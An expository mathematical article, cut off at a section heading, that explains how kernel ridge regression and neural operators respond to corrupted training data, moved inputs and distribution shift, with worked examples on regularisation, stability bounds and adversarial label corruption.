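# Stability of learned operators and kernel regression under perturbed inputs

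## What is a learned operator, and what can disturb it?

A learned operator is a map between spaces of vectors or functions, fitted to examples. It might take the pattern of heating in a metal plate as input and return the temperature at every point. Engineers and scientists build such maps mostly as surrogates, which are fast substitutes for a numerical solver in work that requires many solutions. *Operator Surrogates*, a mathematical survey of the field by Schwab, Westermann and Zech (2026), lists uncertainty quantification, digital twins and inverse problems (finding causes from measured effects) as typical uses.

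Kernel regression is one method of fitting such a map. Mathematicians understand it much better than they understand neural networks, because its solution is an explicit formula. This makes it easier to prove how a fitted model will behave when some of its training examples were wrong, when an input is slightly altered, or when the inputs start to come from a different distribution.

The underlying task is regression, which estimates an unknown function f₀ from n observed pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). It assumes that yᵢ = f₀(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the εᵢ are random errors that average to zero. The estimate f should be close to f₀ at inputs outside the training set. Infinitely many functions pass near any n points, so the data alone cannot determine f. Kernel regression chooses among these functions by favoring smooth ones, and measuring smoothness requires a notion of length for functions.

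### Hilbert spaces and bounded operators

In the plane, the inner product of two arrows multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results, and it determines both the lengths of arrows and the angles between them. A Hilbert space is a vector space that has an inner product and is complete, which means that a sequence has a limit in the space whenever its terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another. The vectors may be functions. For functions on an interval, the integral of u(η)v(η) can serve as the inner product ⟨u, v⟩, and the length of u is ‖u‖ = √⟨u, u⟩. Every Hilbert space satisfies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |⟨u, v⟩| ≤ ‖u‖‖v‖, and much of the theory of stability consists of applying it to well-chosen pairs of vectors.

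A linear operator A between Hilbert spaces is bounded if there is a constant C such that ‖Au‖ ≤ C‖u‖ for every u. The smallest such C is the operator norm of A. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends (1, 0) to (3, 4) and (0, 1) to (0, 5), so it stretches vectors along either coordinate axis by a factor of 5. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), a stretch of √90/√2 ≈ 6.71, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), a stretch of √10/√2 ≈ 2.24. These last two factors are the matrix's singular values, and the larger one is its operator norm. Testing only the coordinate axes would therefore underestimate the norm as 5.

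The same description works for functions. Suppose a thin rod of unit length has unit conductivity and both ends at zero degrees. A steady heat source f then produces the temperature y that solves −y″ = f. The map from f to y is linear, and differentiating twice confirms that it sends the source sin(mπη) to the temperature sin(mπη)/(m²π²), where η is the position along the rod. The singular values are therefore 1/π², 1/(4π²), 1/(9π²) and so on, and the operator norm is 1/π², about 0.10. A source wave with ten times the frequency and the same amplitude has a hundred times less effect on the temperature. Blanchard (2025), in *Lecture notes*, proves that the operator norm is the largest singular value for compact operators, which are those that operators of finite rank can approximate as closely as one likes. The reverse map, from temperature to source, is also linear, but unlike a matrix it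 is unbounded, because it multiplies the m-th wave by m²π², which grows without limit as m increases.

Schwab and colleagues use the same equation as their first model problem, in a plate or solid body whose conductivity a varies from place to place but never falls below some positive a₋. It then reads −∇·(a∇y) = f, with y = 0 on the boundary. To see that the map from f to y is bounded, multiply both sides by y and integrate by parts:

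a₋‖∇y‖² ≤ ∫ a|∇y|² = ∫ f y ≤ ‖f‖‖y‖ ≤ C‖f‖‖∇y‖.

The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The last is Poincaré's inequality, which holds because y vanishes on the boundary, and its constant C depends only on the shape of the body. Dividing by a₋‖∇y‖ gives ‖∇y‖ ≤ (C/a₋)‖f‖.

If the conductivity is also an input, the map is no longer linear (doubling a halves y), so we use a Lipschitz constant instead of an operator norm. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a map if moving the input by a distance h never moves the output by more than Lh. For a linear operator, the smallest such number is the operator norm. The diffusion map is still Lipschitz in the conductivity and the source together, with one constant for changes in the conductivity and another for changes in the source. A surrogate fitted to this map may still be very sensitive to small input changes, because a small average error does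 not limit how steeply the surrogate changes between its training examples.

### From a feature map to a space of functions

A regression prediction is a function's value at a particular input, and the integral inner product does not control such values. Changing a function at a single point leaves every integral unchanged, so a bound on the function's norm does not limit its value at that point. Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces solve this problem because bounding a function's norm in such a space also bounds its value at each input.

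Begin with a feature map φ, which assigns to each input x a vector φ(x) in some Hilbert space. A small example sends the number x to φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²). Every vector f = (a, b, c) now defines a function through the rule f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ = a + √2·bx + cx², and the space of vectors has become a space of quadratic functions. The inner product of two feature vectors works out to

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′² = (1 + xx′)².

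The function k is the kernel. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, is a Hilbert space of functions in which f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ for every function f in the space and every input x. This identity is called the reproducing property. By Cauchy–Schwarz, it gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖√k(x, x), so the norm of f limits its value at each point. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same fact as continuity, meaning that a small change to f within the space changes its value at a fixed x only slightly.

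In practice one chooses the kernel and lets the features follow. Any symmetric function k will do, provided that the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, whatever the points xᵢ and the coefficients cᵢ. The condition is plainly necessary, since that sum is the squared length of Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ). It is also sufficient: by the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, each such kernel has exactly one RKHS. The most familiar choice is the Gaussian kernel,

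k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ℓ²),

where the bandwidth ℓ sets the scale. The kernel equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, about 0.37 when they lie one bandwidth apart and about 0.02 at two bandwidths. Its feature vector φ(x) is itself a function, the bump k(·, x) centred on x, in a space of infinite dimension. Nobody has to write out its coordinates, because the computations need only values of k.

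The RKHS norm ‖f‖ measures how rough f is, and this measure depends on the kernel. Blanchard works out an example on the circle with the kernel k(x, x′) = a₀ + Σ 2aₘcos(m(x − x′)), where the coefficients aₘ are positive. The squared norm of cos(mx) is then proportional to 1/aₘ. If aₘ = m⁻⁴, cos(10x) has a norm one hundred times that of cos(x), although both functions range between −1 and 1. A kernel whose coefficients shrink more slowly penalizes fine detail less.

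Inputs acquire a new distance too. The kernel distance between x and x′ is the distance between their feature vectors, D(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, and expanding the square expresses it through the kernel alone:

D² = ⟨φ(x) − φ(x′), φ(x) − φ(x′)⟩ = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

A function f in the RKHS can change by at most ‖f‖D(x, x′) between inputs x and x′, where D is the kernel distance. For the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth ℓ, two inputs a distance h apart have D² = 2 − 2exp(−h²/ℓ²). With ℓ = 1, D is 0.14 for h = 0.1, 1.12 for h = 1, and 1.41 for h = 3. D stays below √2 however far apart the inputs are. For small h, D is close to √2·h/ℓ, so halving the bandwidth roughly doubles the kernel distance between neighbouring inputs.

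### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression (KRR) selects the function in the RKHS that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The first term is the mean squared error on the training data. The second penalises roughness, and the regularisation parameter λ > 0 sets how strongly. The penalty also makes the problem well-posed, meaning that a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the data.

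The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer has only n unknowns. Kanagawa and colleagues give the standard argument. Split any candidate f into a part that is a combination of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. By the reproducing property, the perpendicular part contributes nothing to any f(xᵢ), so it cannot improve the fit, while it does add to the norm. The minimiser has no such part and must take the form

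f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Let K be the n × n matrix of the values k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and let α and y be the columns of coefficients and outputs. Substituting turns the objective into (1/n)‖Kα − y‖² + λαᵀKα. Setting its derivative to zero gives K(K + nλI)α = Ky, which

α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y

solves. The inverse always exists: K has no negative eigenvalues, and adding nλI lifts each of them to at least nλ. With a single training point and a Gaussian kernel the whole apparatus reduces to f(x) = y₁k(x, x₁)/(1 + λ), a bump over x₁ that stops slightly short of the observed value.

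Some papers sum the squared errors instead of averaging them and write γ for the penalty weight. The two conventions agree when γ = nλ. If some function in the RKHS passes through every training point, then as λ shrinks to zero the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the function of least RKHS norm that does so.

### Neural operators

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which applies an adjustable linear map to its input and then a fixed nonlinear function. A neural operator is a neural network trained to map functions to functions. Two designs are common in the literature. DeepONet (deep operator network) combines a branch network, which takes the input function u and returns coefficients bⱼ(u), with a trunk network, which takes a location η and returns the values tⱼ(η) of learned basis functions. The predicted output function is b₀ + Σ bⱼ(u)tⱼ(η). The Fourier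 neural operator (FNO) instead passes the whole function through its layers. Each layer splits its input into waves, multiplies every wave by a learned factor, reassembles the result, adds a simpler linear term and applies the nonlinearity. Because the learned factors apply to waves rather than grid points, a trained FNO can run on a finer grid than the one used in training. *Helix-FNO* (2026) uses this property to query a surrogate at a different sampling rate from that of the model it imitates.

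Kernel regression can do the same job with little adaptation. Batlle, Darcy and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Methods are Competitive for Operator Learning*, took 1,000 solved examples of the diffusion equation, with the logarithm of the conductivity as input and the solution as output. They recorded each solution at 841 grid points, compressed each input to 202 numbers, and ran 841 kernel regressions, one per output point. With a standard smooth kernel, the relative test error was 2.87 per cent, compared with 2.91 per cent for DeepONet, 2.41 per cent for the FNO and 6.74 per cent for a purely linear fit on the same problem. These errors come from one benchmark and don't measure the effect of disturbed inputs, but they show that theorems about single-output KRR are relevant to operators that people want to learn.

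Fitting works differently in the two families. The KRR objective is convex and has one minimiser, which can be found by solving a linear system. A neural operator depends nonlinearly on its weights, and Schwab and colleagues note that its training objective has multiple local minima. Most exact statements about disturbances concern kernels because there is no formula for the trained network to which one could apply Cauchy–Schwarz.

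### Changed data, moved inputs and new distributions

We write f_S(x) for the prediction at input x of a model fitted to training data S. A disturbance can change either x or S.

The training set S can change, for example when a sensor misreports some of the yᵢ, a record goes missing, or someone plants a false example. A guarantee against such changes bounds the distance between the fitted functions f_S and f_S′ when S and S′ differ only a little. The test input x can also change while the training data and the fitted function stay the same. A guarantee against this bounds the difference between f_S(x) and f_S(x′) for nearby x and x′. Both kinds of guarantee are called "stability", so it is easy to prove one and mistakenly claim the other.

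A model can be stable to errors in its training data yet sensitive to small changes in the test input. Suppose ten weather stations stand one kilometre apart along a straight road, and an analyst fits KRR to predict temperature from position, using a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10 metres and λ = 0.01, so that nλ = 0.1. The bandwidth is so small that the stations have practically no influence on one another, so K is effectively the identity matrix and αᵢ = yᵢ/1.1. If a station reads 10 degrees, the model predicts 9.09 degrees at that spot. An error of 0.1 degrees in that reading changes the prediction by at most 0.09 degrees anywhere on the road, so the procedure slightly damps errors in the readings. But if the data stay the same and the test input moves 20 metres from the station, the kernel value drops to exp(−4) ≈ 0.018 and the prediction falls from 9.09 degrees to 0.17.

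Raising the penalty λ lowers the bump over each station, but moving 20 metres away still removes 98 per cent of the remaining height. The bandwidth causes this drop. It almost entirely determines how the prediction changes when the location shifts, though it does not affect how errors in these readings change the predictions.

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly, in the direction that most damages the output. The attack radius r is the largest distance the attacker may move the input, and the output of a model with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most Lr. Random noise of the same size usually changes the output far less. For a linear function of 10,000 coordinates, a step in a random direction typically changes the output by about one hundredth as much as an equal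 step in the worst direction, so a model can pass every test with random noise and still fail under attack. In *Training Lipschitz continuous operators using reproducing kernels*, van Waarde and Sepulchre (2021) describe neural networks as brittle and susceptible to attack despite their success at image recognition, and they treat the Lipschitz constant as one measure of robustness.

The distribution of inputs can also change, even when every individual input is correct. For example, a surrogate trained on smooth heat sources may later receive jagged ones, which are also legitimate inputs to the same equation. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the relation between input and output stays the same. The usual theory assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from one probability distribution μ, as Schwab and colleagues do for operator surrogates, and measures the error as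 an average over μ. This average can be small even if the errors are very large at inputs that μ rarely produces.

On the road with the ten stations, covariate shift would occur if a delivery firm asked for the temperature at its depots, each halfway between two stations. The model outputs zero degrees at the depots and 20 metres to either side, so moving an input hardly changes its predictions there, and neither does a misread thermometer. But on a day when the whole road is at 10 degrees, those predictions are wrong by 10 degrees.

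## Why does regularisation make the fitted model stable to changes in its training data?

Suppose two thermometers stand one metre apart on a road where the temperature is 10 degrees. One reads 10.1 and the other 9.9. We fit these readings exactly, using a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10 metres. The fitted function has to change by 0.2 degrees within a metre, and a function this smooth can do so only with larger errors farther away. About 7 metres to either side, its predictions differ by 0.86 degrees from those of a fit to correct readings, so the fit amplifies an error of 0.1 degrees almost ninefold. KRR with λ = 0.01 reduces the difference to 0.29 degrees, and λ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.04.

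### Learning as an inverse problem

Regression is an inverse problem, in which the goal is to find the input to a known operator from its output. Let A be the operator that evaluates a function at the training points, so that Af = (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). The task is to find a function f with Af = y, where y is the vector of labels.

A problem is well-posed if a solution exists for all data, is unique and depends continuously on the data. These conditions go back to Jacques Hadamard, and *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) calls a problem ill-posed if it fails any of them. Regression without a penalty can fail the existence condition, because no function passes through two different readings taken at the same place. It fails the uniqueness condition whenever the RKHS contains a non-zero function that vanishes at all the training points, since adding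 this function to a solution gives another solution.

Failures of the third condition are less obvious, and the same lecture notes illustrate them with differentiation. If a measured curve contains an error δ sin(2πkx), its derivative contains an error 2πkδ cos(2πkx). With δ = 0.001 and k = 1,000, an invisible ripple in the curve becomes an error of about 6.3 in the slope, and a higher frequency would make the slope error larger.

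To see how this happens in regression, replace Af = y by the least-squares problem. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives the normal equation

Tf = A\*y, where T = A\*A.

Here A\*, the adjoint of A, turns a list of labels into a function: A\*y = (1/n) Σ yᵢφ(xᵢ). The covariance operator T is defined by Tf = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ). As n grows, T approaches the operator that averages f(x)φ(x) over the whole input distribution μ. Blanchard and Mücke (2016), in *Optimal Rates for Regularization of Statistical Inverse Learning Problems*, use the fact that T and its limit act on the same space of functions to treat the equation from the sample as a slightly perturbed copy of the ideal one.

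The ideal T is compact. By the spectral theorem, which Blanchard states for compact operators that equal their own adjoint, there are perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂, … such that T multiplies each eⱼ by a number tⱼ ≥ 0, its eigenvalue. If infinitely many eigenvalues are positive, they tend to zero, because their sum equals the average of k(x, x) over the inputs. For a Gaussian kernel this average is 1, so at most 100 directions can have an eigenvalue of 0.01 or more. Inverting T multiplies the component along eⱼ by 1/tⱼ, so the inverse is unbounded, like the map from the heated rod's temperature back to its source. Arbitrarily small errors on the right-hand side of the normal equation can therefore produce arbitrarily large errors in f. The T computed from n training points has at most n positive eigenvalues, so the amplification is finite, but the smallest positive eigenvalue usually shrinks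 as n grows.

Blanchard and Mücke work out a case on the unit interval with evenly distributed inputs and the kernel k(x, x′) = min(x, x′) − xx′. The eigenvalues are 1/(π²j²), the same as the singular values of the heated rod, because this kernel is the temperature at x when a unit of heat enters the rod at x′. By the 32nd wave, the eigenvalue has fallen to about 0.0001.

### What the penalty does to noise and to signal

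Adding λ‖f‖² to the mean squared error changes the normal equation to

(T + λ)f = A\*y.

Statisticians call this ridge regression. In the literature on inverse problems it is Tikhonov regularisation, after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. The penalty raises every eigenvalue by λ, so the inverse multiplies the component along eⱼ by 1/(tⱼ + λ), which never exceeds 1/λ. This is the first of two facts on which most stability proofs for kernel regression rest:

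‖(T + λ)⁻¹‖ ≤ 1/λ.

The second concerns labels. Suppose they change from y to y′ while the inputs stay the same, and let ‖y − y′‖ be the root mean square of the changes. The fitted functions then differ by (T + λ)⁻¹A\*(y − y′). Since ‖Aeⱼ‖² = ⟨eⱼ, Teⱼ⟩ = tⱼ, the operator A shrinks the direction eⱼ by a factor √tⱼ on the way from functions to data, and A\* applies the same factor on the way back. A label error along this direction therefore reaches the fitted function multiplied by √t/(t + λ). The square of √t − √λ cannot be negative, so t + λ ≥ 2√(tλ), and the multiplier is at most 1/(2√λ), which it attains when t = λ. Hence

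‖f − f′‖ ≤ ‖y − y′‖/(2√λ).

By the reproducing property, no prediction changes by more than √k(x, x) times this amount. For the two thermometers with λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 degrees, and the largest change was 0.29. Using only the first fact and bounding A\* and (T + λ)⁻¹ separately would have given a weaker bound, with a factor of 100 instead of 5 at this λ.

Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001, plain inversion multiplies label noise by 1/√0.0001 = 100. Regularisation with λ = 0.01 reduces the multiplier to 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99.

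The same step nearly erases the signal. If the true function has a component a in this direction, the noiseless labels contain √t·a, and KRR returns t/(t + λ)·a, which is 0.0099a. Noise and signal both shrink by a factor of 101, so the ratio between them is unchanged, as it would be under any method that multiplies each direction by a fixed number. The penalty replaces one error, 100 times the noise, with another, the loss of 99 per cent of a. This reduces the overall error if a is less than roughly 100 times the noise in that direction. That is a reasonable assumption about the fine detail of a smooth function, but a poor one if the analyst wants to recover that detail.

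*Learning a regression function via Tikhonov regularization* bounds the total error by the sum of a regularisation error and a sample error. The regularisation error grows with λ, while the sample error falls as λ grows and the solution becomes less sensitive to the data. Some intermediate λ minimises the sum.

Choosing a good λ requires some knowledge of the noise. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (2026) cites a proof that solving an ill-posed problem requires knowing the size δ of the data error and using it explicitly. A fixed rule that maps data to a solution without using δ is suitable only for well-posed problems and for "conditionally well-posed" ones, which become well-posed once the solution is restricted to a suitable set. Ridge regression shows why. The noise term δ/(2√λ) vanishes along with δ only if λ shrinks more slowly than δ², while the lost signal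 returns only if λ shrinks to zero, so no single λ chosen in advance achieves both. The proof concerns arbitrary errors of size δ. In regression, the errors are random and there are many readings, so the data usually contain evidence of the noise level, and Blanchard and Mücke's recommended λ depends on the noise variance divided by n.

### Spectral filters and early stopping

Tikhonov regularisation replaces the factor 1/t by 1/(t + λ), but other replacements also work. A spectral filter is a family of functions g_λ(t), and the fitted function is g_λ(T)A\*y, where g_λ acts on each eigenvalue of T and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Blanchard and Mücke scale the problem so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1, then require constants D and E, the same for every λ, such that |t·g_λ(t)| ≤ D and |g_λ(t)| ≤ E/λ. They also require the residual r_λ(t) = 1 − t·g_λ(t), the share of the signal that the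 filter loses, to stay bounded. Multiplying the two inequalities and taking the square root gives √t·|g_λ(t)| ≤ √(DE/λ), so every such filter has a guarantee against label errors of the same order as ridge regression, 1/√λ.

The bluntest filter is the spectral cut-off, which uses 1/t for eigenvalues of at least λ and zero for the rest. A less obvious one is gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks. Start from f = 0 and repeatedly subtract the gradient Tf − A\*y. If b is the component of A\*y along some direction, the component of f there goes from a to (1 − t)a + b at each step. After k steps it equals

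b·(1 + (1 − t) + … + (1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹) = b·(1 − (1 − t)ᵏ)/t.

Early stopping after k steps is a spectral filter with λ = 1/k. The fit converges within a few steps along directions with large eigenvalues, but has hardly changed along those with small eigenvalues when training stops. Early stopping therefore regularises without a penalty in the objective. After k steps, a label error changes the fitted function by at most √k times the size of the error. The table compares 100 steps with ridge regression at λ = 0.01.

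| Eigenvalue | Noise multiplier, plain inversion | Noise multiplier, ridge | Noise multiplier, 100 steps | Signal kept, ridge | Signal kept, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 2.87 | 3.16 | 90.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.00 | 6.34 | 50% | 63.4% |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The two filters behave alike at the bottom of the table and differ at the top, where ridge regression loses 9 per cent of a signal that the data determine well. A filter's qualification measures this defect. It is the largest q for which |r_λ(t)|·t^q ≤ γλ^q at every t, with a constant γ that does not depend on λ. For ridge regression r_λ(t) = λ/(t + λ), so r_λ(t)·t is below λ and the condition holds for q = 1. It fails for every q > 1, because at t = 1 the left side is about λ, which exceeds γλ^q when λ is small enough. The qualification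 of ridge regression is therefore 1, whereas gradient descent and the cut-off satisfy the condition for every q.

The qualification matters when the true function is very smooth. If f₀ = Tˢh for some function h of moderate norm, then f₀ lies mostly in directions with large eigenvalues, and the norm of the lost signal is at most a constant times λˢ, provided that s does not exceed the qualification. With ridge regression, smoothness beyond s = 1 does not improve this bound. This effect, known as saturation, slows convergence for such functions. Rastogi and Mathé (2020), in *Inverse Learning in Hilbert Scales*, show that Tikhonov regularisation saturates later if the penalty is λ‖Lf‖² instead, where L is typically a differential operator that penalises roughness more heavily.

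### Moved training inputs and replaced examples

Errors in the training inputs are harder to treat than errors in the labels, since they change T as well as the right-hand side. Let f be the KRR solution for the original data, and let f′ and T′ belong to the altered data. Writing out both normal equations and subtracting gives

(T′ + λ)(f′ − f) = (1/n) Σ [(yᵢ′ − f(xᵢ′))φ(xᵢ′) − (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))φ(xᵢ)].

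Each example contributes its residual, the gap between its label and the prediction, times its feature vector. The first fact implies that the norm of f′ − f is at most 1/λ times the norm of the right-hand side.

Suppose the labels stay the same and lie between −M and M, and let κ² be the largest value of k(x, x). When an input moves from xᵢ to xᵢ′, both its feature vector and the prediction there change in proportion to the kernel distance D(xᵢ, xᵢ′). The second fact limits ‖f‖ to M/(2√λ), and collecting the terms gives

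‖f′ − f‖ ≤ (M/λ)(1 + κ/√λ) × (average of D(xᵢ, xᵢ′)).

The bandwidth matters because it determines D. Suppose a clerk records one of the ten weather stations 20 metres from its true position. With a bandwidth of 10 metres, the kernel distance is 1.40, and the prediction at the true position collapses just as it did when the test input moved that far. The inequality still holds, but the result is not stable in the ordinary sense. With a bandwidth of a kilometre, the kernel distance would be only 0.03.

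Now replace one complete example, input and label together, and leave the other n − 1 alone. Only one term of the sum survives. If no residual exceeds B, then

‖f′ − f‖ ≤ 2κB/(λn).

Replacing one training example changes the fitted function by at most 2κB/(λn) in the kernel's norm. A prediction changes by at most κ times that amount, and the squared error changes by at most 2B times the change in the prediction, so the squared error changes by at most β = 4κ²B²/(λn). Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff called this kind of property uniform stability: the loss changes by at most β whichever example is replaced and wherever the model is tested. With κ = B = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, β is 0.04. Reducing λ to 0.0001 raises β to 4, which is useless as a bound because the squared error cannot exceed 1 when B = 1.

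Uniform stability also limits how far the training error can understate the test error. Let S be the training set, let z be a fresh example from the same distribution, and let S′ be S with its i-th example zᵢ replaced by z. Since f_S was not trained on z, its average loss at z is the test error. Because zᵢ and z are independent draws from one distribution, swapping them changes no average, so the average loss of f_S′ at z equals the average loss of f_S at zᵢ, which is the training error. The average gap between test and training error is therefore the average difference between the losses of f_S and f_S′ at z, which is at most β.

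Swapping the names is valid only if z comes from the same distribution as the training data. So the argument fails for inputs from a new distribution and for inputs that an attacker has altered after seeing the model.

### When the whole data set is suspect

In practice every record may be slightly wrong. Zhang, Xu and Sun (2024), in *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation*, suppose that the analyst should have received N independent examples from a distribution P but received them from another distribution Q. Since the examples are random, the fitted function is too, so they compare the distributions of the fitted functions in the two cases. They measure the distance between distributions by the Kantorovich metric, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They show that the distance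 between the distributions of fitted functions is at most a constant times the distance between P and Q, as long as the regularisation parameter λ stays above some fixed τ > 0.

The proof starts from a Lipschitz bound much like the one for moved inputs. Altering the data moves the fitted function by at most a constant times 1/(λN) times the total displacement of the examples. The total displacement is N times the average, so N cancels and collecting more data does not change the guarantee. The guarantee covers convex losses whose derivative is Lipschitz, including the squared loss, but only under restrictions that in practice amount to bounded data. A second theorem, without an explicit constant, allows λ to shrink to zero if the unregularised problem for P has a unique solution.

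Zhang and colleagues point out where the model of independent draws from Q fits badly: a few records may be grossly wrong while the rest are sound. They quote an older estimate that 1 to 10 per cent of routine data are gross errors. For such cases they study the influence function, which is the rate at which the fitted function changes as one mixes a small probability of a single bad example (x, y) into the distribution. For KRR a short calculation from the normal equation gives

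(T + λ)⁻¹[(y − f(x))φ(x) − λf].

The change in the fit grows in proportion to the wrong label y. Regularisation controls how much the fit changes per unit of error, but a large enough error in the label can still change the fit by an arbitrarily large amount.

One remedy is the least absolute deviations estimator, which minimises the mean of |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| instead of the mean squared residual. The slope of the absolute loss doesn't grow with the residual, which limits each example's effect on the fit. With the penalty λ‖f‖², changing one label then moves the function by at most κ/(λn), however large the new label is. *Generalized nonparametric regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2026) studies this estimator alongside least squares, and its simulations include errors from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance.

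The other remedy is to discard impossible labels. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, assume that the true function stays between −M and M, and that an adversary, who must stay within the same range to escape detection, may rewrite any q of the n labels. The estimator is the cubic smoothing spline, a close relative of KRR for one-dimensional inputs that penalises λ∫(f″)² instead of the full RKHS norm. Up to constant factors, they bound its expected squared error, averaged over the interval, by

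λ∫(f₀″)² + σ²/(nλ^(1/4)) + q²(M² + σ²)/(n²√λ),

where σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise. The first term is lost signal, the second is noise, and the third is the adversary's contribution. To derive the last term, they write the spline's prediction as a weighted sum of the labels. Only q labels differ from their honest values, so the damage is at most q/n times the largest change in a label times the largest weight, and a larger λ spreads the weights more evenly.

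If q is below about n^0.4, or 40 labels in 10,000, the adversary does not affect the rate at which the error falls. For larger q, the λ that minimises the bound is of order (q/n)^(4/3). With 250 bad labels in 10,000, this is roughly twelve times the λ for clean data, ignoring constants. The error still tends to zero as n grows, provided that q/n does too.

The stability bound for labels already makes this plausible for KRR. If q labels change by at most 2M each, the root-mean-square change over all n labels is at most 2M√(q/n). The fitted function therefore moves by at most M√(q/(λn)), which tends to zero if λ shrinks more slowly than q/n. Moradi and colleagues obtain a faster rate by using the spline's specific weights.

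They also show that no estimator can do without the condition on q/n. The argument compares the zero function with a function that differs from it only on an interval of length q/n, where it rises to a height of order q/n. About q training points lie in this interval, and an adversary who changes their labels can make the two functions impossible to tell apart. Any estimator must then be wrong about one of them, with a squared error of order (q/n)³. If a constant share of labels is bad, more data cannot remove this error. This limit is far below the error the spline achieves: for q/n = 0.01, the two expressions are one in a million and about 0.002. These results don't establish whether a better estimator exists.

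Moradi and colleagues fitted x sin(x) between −10 and 10 with q labels set to 10, either at random places or in one consecutive block. The error fell as n grew, at rates consistent with the upper bound, for both q = n^0.3 and q = n^0.6. These experiments illustrate the theorem using two simple attacks on one function, without a search for the worst case.

For KRR with a fixed λ, the map from training data to fitted function is continuous, and on bounded data it is Lipschitz with explicit constants. These constants grow at different rates as λ shrinks. For a kernel with κ = 1, reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the bound by 10 for label errors, by 100 for one replaced example if the residuals stay the same size, and by about 900 for moved training inputs. All of these bounds compare two fitted functions at the same test input x, and they do not limit the difference between f(x) and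 f(x′) for a single fitted function f.

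## How close does kernel regression come to the true function?

As λ grows, KRR approaches the zero function, which is perfectly stable but almost always inaccurate. The stability bounds compare one fit with another, so they don't measure how close a fit is to the true function f₀. That accuracy depends on f₀, and some assumption about f₀ is unavoidable because, as Blanchard and Mücke recall, for any estimator some distribution of examples makes the error shrink arbitrarily slowly.

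### Bias and variance

The error is the squared difference between the fitted function f and the true function f₀, averaged over the input distribution μ. From here on, T is the ideal covariance operator, with eigenvectors eⱼ and eigenvalues tⱼ.

Write f₀ = Σ aⱼeⱼ. In the normal equation (T + λ)f = A\*y, the right-hand side has the component tⱼaⱼ + zⱼ along eⱼ, where zⱼ = (1/n) Σ εᵢeⱼ(xᵢ) collects the noise. The average of eⱼ(x)² over μ is ⟨eⱼ, Teⱼ⟩ = tⱼ, so zⱼ has variance σ²tⱼ/n if each label error has variance σ². Dividing by tⱼ + λ and subtracting aⱼ gives the error along eⱼ:

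−λaⱼ/(tⱼ + λ) + zⱼ/(tⱼ + λ).

An error of size c along eⱼ adds tⱼc² to the mean squared error, again because eⱼ(x)² averages to tⱼ. Summing over all directions, the expected mean squared error is approximately

Σ λ²tⱼaⱼ²/(tⱼ + λ)² + (σ²/n) Σ tⱼ²/(tⱼ + λ)².

The first sum is the squared bias, the error that would remain if the labels were noiseless. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise. The formula is approximate because it uses the ideal T where KRR uses the sample version. Blanchard and Mücke bound the difference with concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value.

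Each term of the variance is at most tⱼ/(tⱼ + λ), and the sum of these fractions is the effective dimension,

N(λ) = Σ tⱼ/(tⱼ + λ).

A direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension N(λ) if its eigenvalue is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below, so N(λ) is roughly the number of directions that the penalty barely shrinks. The variance is at most σ²N(λ)/n, which is also the variance of ordinary least squares with N(λ) adjustable parameters. For the kernel min(x, x′) − xx′ on the unit interval, whose eigenvalues are 1/(π²j²), the effective dimension is 4.5 at λ = 0.01 and 49.5 at λ = 0.0001. With 1,000 readings and σ² = 1, this decrease in λ raises the variance bound from 0.0045 to 0.0495.

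The bias depends on how f₀ is distributed over the eigenvectors, which a source condition restricts. This condition is the smoothness assumption from the discussion of saturation, f₀ = T^ν h, together with a bound ‖h‖ ≤ R. (The exponent is now ν because we use s for another kind of smoothness.) Along each eigenvector, it means that aⱼ = tⱼ^ν hⱼ. When ν = 0, the condition requires only that f₀ belong to the RKHS and have norm at most R.

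For ν between 0 and 1/2, each term of the bias contains the factor

t^(ν+1/2) · λ/(t + λ) = λ^(ν+1/2) · [t/(t + λ)]^(ν+1/2) · [λ/(t + λ)]^(1/2−ν).

Both brackets are at most 1, so the factor is at most λ^(ν+1/2), and the squared bias is at most R²λ^(2ν+1).

### From the balance to a rate

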